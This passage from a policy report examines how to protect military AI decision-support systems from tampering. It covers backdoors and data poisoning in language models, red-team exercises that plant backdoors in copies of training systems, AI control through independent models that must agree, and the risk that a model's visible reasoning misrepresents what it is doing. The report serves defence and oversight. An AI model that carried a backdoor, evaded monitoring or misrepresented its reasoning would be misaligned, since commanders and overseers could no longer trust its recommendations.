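The public disagreement was about what the Pentagon could do with Claude, not about evidence that an adversary had tampered with it. The Pentagon could argue that a supplier is less dependable in wartime if it reserves the right to refuse some uses, but that is mainly a question of availability. A supplier that can update a model could also change the model's behaviour in the middle of a war. That is a real threat to integrity, but any company that updates its own models inside military systems poses the same threat.

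The episode shows that the Pentagon can remove a major AI supplier within months, which would be useful if it found a backdoor. But because the Pentagon used this power in a contract dispute, excluding a company is now a less useful warning to allies and contractors, who can no longer assume that the reason is a suspected compromise. Replacing the model also has a security drawback, because testers have to start again with a different one.

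### NATO, Britain and the European Union

NATO adopted principles for military AI in 2021, including reliability, traceability and human control, and its AI strategy calls for protecting AI from interference, manipulation and sabotage. The principles guide members but carry no penalties, and each country applies them through its own rules. The lack of common enforcement matters more since NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System in 2025. Several countries may now act on recommendations from one system, while its data come from members with different security standards.

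Britain has a rulebook that covers AI-DSS directly. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, published in November 2024, applies to AI across defence and not only to weapons, so it avoids the gap in Directive 3000.09. It makes each defence organisation appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, requires teams to manage risks throughout a system's life, and sends the riskiest projects to higher levels for approval. The standard is clearer than the American one, but oversight is not necessarily more independent, because the ministry wrote the rules for itself and also enforces them.

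The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, such as software that ranks military targets. Its rules for high-risk civilian systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will require protection against data poisoning, manipulated inputs and other attacks on models. Armed forces may still benefit indirectly, because the act also sets security duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and armed forces buy some of these models. National governments can set stricter rules for their own forces.

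### Scoring the US position

The six features that distinguish strong protection of critical infrastructure give different results for ordinary military cybersecurity and for attacks specific to AI.

| Feature | Ordinary cybersecurity | Attacks specific to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Named authority | Partial: several offices share responsibility | Partial: the law creates an assessment team, but other offices keep overlapping roles |
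| Specified threat | Partial: assessments differ between programmes | Partial: the law lists attacks but does not define an attacker to defeat |
| Binding standards | Yes, for national security systems | Partial: Congress has ordered them, but the Pentagon has not clearly published them |
| Independent inspection | Partial: outside auditors check some programmes, while many contractors assess themselves | No regular outside inspection |
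| Incident reporting | Yes, for agencies and many contractors | Proposed |
| Money with penalties | Partial: large budgets, with penalties mainly for contractors | No dedicated public budget or specific penalties |

The House subcommittee's proposals support the low score for named authority. One would require the Pentagon to choose a single official to be responsible for the security of its networks, and to review the roles of five existing offices and commands.

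If a full feature counts as one point and a partial one as half, ordinary cybersecurity scores four out of six and protection against AI-specific attacks scores one and a half. A nuclear plant would score five and a half, losing half a point because the threat it must defend against excludes enemy states. The scores are crude because they give a reporting deadline the same weight as an inspection and ignore how well each feature works. They also rely on public information. If the Pentagon has put the policy required by section 1512 into force without publishing it, the AI score would rise to two.

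## How could the security effort be raised, and at what cost?

Proposals for protecting AI range from better record-keeping, which takes little more than staff time, to building secure data centres, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. Most focus on the companies that develop AI, so they would protect an AI-DSS's models better than the reports and images it takes in.

### Why the market provides too little security

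Companies work hard to keep their AI services running because an outage quickly costs them revenue and customers. A corrupted model, however, still answers questions, so customers keep paying for it. Banerjee and Aarne conclude that market forces give companies strong reason to protect availability but little reason to protect integrity.

Suppose a $10 million security measure would cut the yearly chance of a hidden compromise in a military model from 5 to 1 per cent. If a compromise would cost the force $1 billion, the measure would save it $40 million a year on average. The supplier would lose perhaps $100 million in future business, and only if someone discovered the compromise. If the chance of discovery were one in five, the measure would save the supplier $800,000 a year on average. The supplier therefore has no commercial reason to spend the $10 million, although the force would gain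 four times that amount each year.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the think tank Institute for Progress, Nevo gives a similar example. If a foreign state plants a backdoor for use in a future war, the developer's profits do not suffer in peacetime. Nevo also blames competition, since a company that spends heavily on security can fall behind rivals that do not. That pressure may be easing. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) note that prominent AI companies have called for a slowdown in their own development of frontier models. But even with less competition, the customer would still bear most of the loss from a compromised model.

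Buyers could reward secure suppliers if they could recognise them. A force usually cannot inspect a commercial model's training data, and its tests may miss a well-hidden backdoor. If two models perform equally well in a demonstration and one costs 10 per cent more because its developer vetted the data carefully, the purchasing officer has only the developer's word that the model is more secure. The officer will often choose the cheaper one, which discourages developers from vetting carefully.

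Developers have a strong reason to prevent theft, because a stolen model helps their competitors. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone*, published in August 2026, points out that this protection stops at the company's own perimeter.

### Making AI a critical infrastructure sector

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit group, wants the president to make AI the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector. The sector would include AI developers, data centres, chip makers and the platforms that deliver models to customers. A lead agency would coordinate with companies, identify the most important ones and help write security standards. Intelligence agencies would assess threats to the sector and share what they could with industry. Companies would have to report serious incidents under CIRCIA once its final rule takes effect.

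Americans for Responsible Innovation relies on a four-part test that CISA proposed for new sectors. A candidate must be a coherent sector, its disruption must be debilitating, existing rules must fail to manage its risks, and it must be likely to benefit from coordination. In 2024 the president declined to create new sectors for space and the bioeconomy. Officials said space was already part of many other sectors and the bioeconomy's risks were not distinctive enough. The group argues that AI is different because no authority covers its risks as a whole, and because poisoned training data and stolen models have no close parallel in other sectors.

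That argument is stronger for commercial developers than for military systems. The Pentagon already has authority over military AI, and contractors that build an AI-DSS belong to the defence industrial base. Designation would mainly help protect the general-purpose models inside the system. An intelligence warning could help a developer stop an intruder from altering a model months before the model reached Maven, but it would not help an analyst recognise a decoy.

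Designation by itself would cost little beyond staff at the lead agency and reporting work at the companies. Binding standards would cost more and need further legislation. The group asks Congress to have CISA set up a task force to audit the security of AI data centres and develop enforceable standards with the companies.

The choice of lead agency could delay all this. The report's co-author Jessica Maksimov told CyberScoop that CISA makes the most sense as lead agency because it already manages eight sectors and coordinates across government. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, predicted that agencies would fight over the role, because the Commerce and Treasury departments have had more influence over AI policy under President Trump. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that public discussions of the new task force have left CISA out.

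CISA may also lack the staff to lead a new sector. It has lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, and the president's budget proposed cutting up to $707 million and 766 more jobs, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). Its acting director has since told employees that it plans to hire more than 300 people. With a weak lead agency, the new sector could easily end up as poorly protected as the water sector.

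A partial alternative is to add individual companies to existing sectors, which Hayden said CISA's director can do under ANCHOR-CI, the partnership framework introduced in July. CISA is also shifting its attention from broad sectors to the specific systems that adversaries are most likely to attack, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. Adding the few developers whose models run on classified networks would be quicker than defining a whole sector, but it would not create the specialised lead agency that the group wants.

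### Security levels designed against theft

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report that Nevo led, defines five security levels for AI developers. "Weights" is another word for most of a model's parameters. Each level describes the most capable attacker that a developer should be able to stop. Banerjee and Aarne give the resources behind the top three levels:

| Level | Attackers | People | Budget |
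|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, insiders | About 10 | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by many foreign intelligence agencies | About 100 for a year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 for several years | Up to about $1 billion |

These levels could supply the specified threat that rules for military AI lack. Unlike the nuclear industry's design basis threat, they include enemy states.

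However, RAND designed the levels to prevent theft, and some defences against theft do little against tampering. One such defence limits how much data can leave the computers that hold a model. If the limit were 1 gigabyte a day, a thief would need about five and a half years to copy a model with a trillion parameters, which takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. The limit would not stop poisoned documents, because they come in from outside. They can also be small. The 250 used in the experiment by Souly and colleagues contained about 290,000 tokens, or little more than a megabyte of text.

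Preventing theft still helps integrity indirectly, because a thief with the model's parameters can use an exact copy to design printed patches or planted texts that mislead the model. Banerjee and Aarne want the standards agency NIST to write a common standard for preventing theft and tampering. To protect integrity, it would require provenance records, approval by several people for sensitive changes, and regular checks that the model in service matches the signed original. Users could also verify which model and standing instructions produced an answer. The standard would be voluntary, but the Pentagon could make compliance a condition of its contracts.

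Nevo proposes a national programme that would address malicious modification and sabotage as well as theft. Over two to three years, it would develop the tools for SL5 without necessarily requiring anyone to use them immediately. The government could then raise security quickly if a model became vital to national defence. When Nevo wrote, no facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states.

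The programme would start with small secure data centres that run finished models but do not pretrain new ones. *After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends a similar pilot to find out what advanced security would cost. Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest one specifically for AI-DSS that would also cover fine-tuning. Such a facility could stop an intruder from stealing or replacing Maven's models, but it would not remove a backdoor already present when a model arrived.

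Full-scale SL5 data centres, where companies could also train models, would cost tens of billions of dollars. In Nevo's plan, the government would own them and run them in partnership with industry, much as it does the national laboratories. Taxpayers would probably bear much of the cost, while the companies would have to accept vetted staff and tighter limits on access. Even these data centres would not protect the reports and images that an AI-DSS takes in.

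### Reporting incidents and sharing warnings

Pooled reports can reveal an attack that no single command would notice. Suppose ten commands each normally find one error a month about one type of launcher, and an attacker raises this to three. A command would see three or more errors by chance in about 8 per cent of months, so none of the ten would have much reason to investigate. An office that collected all the reports would see 30 errors where it expected ten, which would happen by chance less than once in a million months.

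Aviation and nuclear power offer two models for collecting incident reports. American pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Nuclear operators must report the most serious attacks within an hour. Ortega, who compared these industries with AI, recommends that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system. They would then notify a government agency of incidents, and the agency would help them change their procedures.

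An AI-DSS probably needs both kinds of reporting. Units should have to report confirmed tampering within hours, because others may be using the same model or database. Analysts are more likely to report near misses if they will not be punished for almost approving a bad strike. The duty to report also needs a threshold for what counts. The reviewers in the earlier example raised 148 objections in a day, most of them false alarms. If they reported every one, a single system would generate about 54,000 reports a year, and the few that mattered would be hard to find.

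Companies also need some legal protection to share warnings. Banerjee and Aarne propose an information-sharing centre, the AI-ISAC, in which the main developers and cloud companies would exchange warnings with the NSA, the FBI, CISA and the office that oversees US intelligence. They note that existing antitrust exemptions may not cover details of data poisoning, so the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have to create an explicit exemption. An AI-DSS would benefit more if the centre also admitted Palantir and the contractors that label images, which are not among the proposed members.

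The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan also calls for an AI-ISAC, but according to Banerjee and Aarne it would serve infrastructure operators that use AI, not frontier developers. A CISA official was still discussing plans for it in February 2026, according to CyberScoop. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that in July the White House announced a separate group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information on cybersecurity vulnerabilities. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reports that on 12 November the AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. Such reports may not reveal attacks on AI systems themselves, such as poisoned training data.

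Even specialists at the same think tank disagree about who should collect the information. Banerjee and Aarne would put their centre in DHS, while Rosen and Covino want the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to collect warnings about AI risks. An intelligence office can handle classified evidence more easily, but companies may be more willing to share their failures with a civilian agency.

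### Government red teams and research

Banerjee and Aarne base their proposal for government red teams on a classified 1997 exercise called Eligible Receiver. An NSA team used only publicly available tools to simulate attacks on critical infrastructure and military networks. The weaknesses the team exposed prompted the reforms that eventually led to US Cyber Command.

Few people are expert at both breaking into networks and corrupting models, so Banerjee and Aarne would split the work. Intelligence agency teams would try to reach a developer's training data and computers. Private companies that specialise in AI security would assume this break-in had succeeded and try to plant a backdoor. They would work on copies of the training system, because poisoning a real model could ruin an expensive training run. In the first round, they would have full access and know the defences. They would then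 lose these advantages one by one in later rounds, to show how much protection a developer needs.

One or two companies would volunteer for the exercises in the first year and two or three more in the second. By the third year, participation could become mandatory for developers with large federal contracts. For an AI-DSS, the exercises would help cover the language models that DARPA's SABER programme leaves out. But Banerjee and Aarne are unsure how to test poisoning during pretraining, because later training may remove the effect and a realistic test would require a very expensive training run.

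Nevo wants tougher exercises every quarter, in which the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would use physical break-ins, deception of staff and zero-days. These exercises would be more realistic, but using a zero-day in one risks revealing a flaw the agencies want to save for real operations.

Miyazono estimates in *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* that a pilot would cost $250 million, including rigorous red-team tests of how leading companies select training data and carry out the later stages of training. That sum is about 0.02 per cent of the $1.15 trillion in the fiscal 2027 defence bill. Money may therefore be a smaller obstacle than persuading companies to let government hackers attack systems that contain their trade secrets.

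Some of the necessary defences do not exist yet. Banerjee and Aarne recommend three new programmes at research agencies such as DARPA and IARPA. The first would look for ways to detect subverted models and remove backdoors that nobody has found. The second would develop secure infrastructure for training and running AI. The third would study AI control, which means getting useful work from a model that may be compromised, for example by limiting what it can see and requiring independent models to agree before a high-stakes action.

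AI control is especially relevant to an AI-DSS because it does not require proof that the model is uncompromised. Its weakness is that supposedly independent models may share a fault. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that a few companies supply most foundation models (general-purpose models that others build on) and that their training data overlap substantially. Two models that learned from the same poisoned web pages could give the same wrong answer.

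### Purchasing standards

The Pentagon can set security terms in its contracts without waiting for a designation or a new data centre. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want a common purchasing framework that would require every AI-DSS to resist manipulation and reliably follow its commanders' intent. Contracts could also require suppliers to provide readable records of a model's reasoning and declare where those records are unreliable. Declaring this has become more important now that visible reasoning is a weaker guide to what a model is doing.

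Such terms address the underinvestment problem because suppliers can include the cost of security in their bids. The force would pay more, but it also gains most from the protection. In the earlier example, it could pay the supplier $10 million for the measure and still gain $30 million overall. But the terms need independent checks, or a careless supplier could charge the higher price and declare itself compliant.

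The Pentagon's bargaining power is growing. Banerjee and Aarne report that the potential value of its AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. Very strict terms could still drive away suppliers that do much more business with commercial customers, or small suppliers that cannot afford the paperwork. The Pentagon suspended outside cybersecurity assessments of contractors in July because it was concerned about losing these small suppliers.

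Rosen and Anderson-Samways also recommend measures for the force itself. They would extend Directive 3000.09 to AI-DSS, make one named person accountable for each engagement with an AI-generated target, and require a careful human review of every such target at each stage. If each review took 15 minutes and each target passed through three stages, 1,000 targets would require 750 hours, or 63 people each working a 12-hour shift. That is more than three times the 20 or so people who ran the XVIII Airborne Corps targeting cell. Careful review on this scale would offset some of the staff savings that make an AI-DSS attractive.

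### The dispute over speed

Almost all these measures take time, and the Pentagon's leaders regard delay as the greater danger. In the AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 to senior leaders and commanders, Secretary Pete Hegseth called for faster adoption of military AI (Department of War, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes the memorandum's central claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

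The strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows AI delivery, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth says the department now treats obstacles in data sharing, security authorisation, testing and contracting as "operational risks". The board cannot waive section 1513, which is law, but the section also requires the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of security against slower AI development.

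The argument for deploying systems quickly has some merit. An enemy that adopts better software first may find targets faster, and soldiers can die while a useful system waits for approval. Delay can also harm security, because an old model may have weaknesses that a newer one fixes.

Suppose a new model would raise the share of correct recommendations from 90 to 92 per cent. At 340 recommendations a day, delaying it by a month for extra testing would mean about 200 more wrong recommendations. Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance that the model has a backdoor, and the extra tests would find it half the time. For the backdoor risk alone to justify the delay, a backdoor would have to do as much harm as about 40,000 ordinary errors, equivalent to every recommendation being wrong for about 120 days. On these numbers, commanders should not wait a month just to look for sabotage.

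But tests also find ordinary faults. Suppose one new model in ten is five percentage points worse than the old one in combat conditions and, without testing, would stay in use for 100 days, making 1,700 extra errors. Testing that always caught such models would prevent an average of 170 errors per new model, nearly as many as the delay causes. The dispute depends heavily on how often new models fail outside the laboratory, and the Pentagon has published too little to establish that rate.

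Critics argue that adopting AI quickly without testing it weakens the forces it is meant to help. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), a paper from the AI Now Institute, argues that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have replaced established safety methods with vaguer ones, lowering the standard and making military adoption easier. In its summary, the institute compares this with nuclear systems, which have had to meet much stricter safety and reliability requirements.

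In AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, says that testing and risk assessment usually take significantly longer than the schedules of four frontier AI contracts allowed. The Pentagon had also recently halved its operational test office. In the institute's *U.S. military is using AI to help plan Iran air attacks*, she calls speed "a cover for indiscriminate targeting", given how inaccurate the models are. The first criticism is easier to support than the second, which depends on accuracy figures and commanders' intentions that outsiders mostly cannot check.

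A commentary in War on the Rocks, an online national security journal, argues that operators learn to distrust a model and work around it if nobody has mapped how it fails. Even an impatient commander therefore has a practical reason to want tests, because getting a model to units within 30 days of its release doesn't make the force faster if operators don't use it.

Commanders can avoid part of this trade-off by matching the amount of testing to how a model will be used. A new model could draft supply plans soon after its release while the old one continued to rank targets. Testers could run both on the same live data and investigate where their outputs differed. Routine work would then get new models with little delay, but the force would have to pay to run two models, and the comparison would not expose a backdoor whose trigger never appeared in that data.

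### Secrecy and dependence on a few suppliers

Secrecy makes some attacks harder, since an enemy that does not know which model a system uses has to guess. Banerjee and Aarne would therefore classify the results of their red-team exercises and share only anonymised lessons among the participating companies. But secrecy keeps outside researchers from finding flaws, and a small contractor without cleared staff might never learn that another supplier suffered the same attack. A government can reduce these drawbacks by publishing the type of weakness and the remedy without naming the affected system.

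High security standards also tend to reduce the number of suppliers, because only a few companies can afford cleared staff and isolated data centres. A force that depends on those companies has less power to refuse a price or a risky update. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a warning from NIST about "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organisations rely on the same model and so can all fail together.

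Using more suppliers raises the chance that at least one is compromised. If each of eight suppliers had an independent 2 per cent chance of compromise in a year, the chance of at least one compromise would be 15 per cent. But each would handle only part of the work, so a single compromise would do less damage than one at a sole supplier.

Every supplier also needs testing. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon has not added evaluation staff, infrastructure or legal capacity to match the eight frontier AI companies now cleared for its most highly classified networks. If each company released a new model every two months, and a team needed two months to test each model, the Pentagon would need eight teams to test all 48 models released each year.

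### Cheap measures and slow ones

The proposals differ enormously in cost, and the few public estimates cover only some of them.

| Measure | Estimated cost | Who would pay | When it could start to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source labels, known-answer tests and near-miss reports | No public estimate; mostly staff time | Units that use an AI-DSS | Weeks to months |
| A stronger CAISI, the government's AI testing centre | At least $84 million a year | Congress | After the next budget |
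| Security terms in new contracts | No public estimate | The Pentagon, through higher prices | As it signs contracts |
| Pilot red-teaming of leading AI companies | $250 million | Government | One to two years |
| Full-scale SL5 data centres | Tens of billions of dollars | Government, with industry partners | Several years |

Rosen and Covino suggested the figure for CAISI and proposed giving it a legal mandate and a larger role in evaluating models. The timings are rough judgements. Hiring could easily delay the work in the middle rows, because the testing centre, the red teams and the AI companies could all be recruiting from the same small group of specialists.

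The cheapest measures are also the best defence against some of the most practical attacks. Labelling a forum post about a closed bridge with its source can prevent three reports that repeat it from being mistaken for independent confirmations. A secure data centre cannot prevent that mistake. The expensive measures matter most against a state that is willing to spend years inside a developer's network.

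Even cheap security measures can become expensive if they are delayed. Pendleton and colleagues compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet without foreseeing the attacks that would follow. They warn that mistakes will be much harder and costlier to correct once AI is built into essential services. For an AI-DSS, the clearest example is provenance, because a unit can start labelling its sources now but may never be able to trace older, unlabelled reports.
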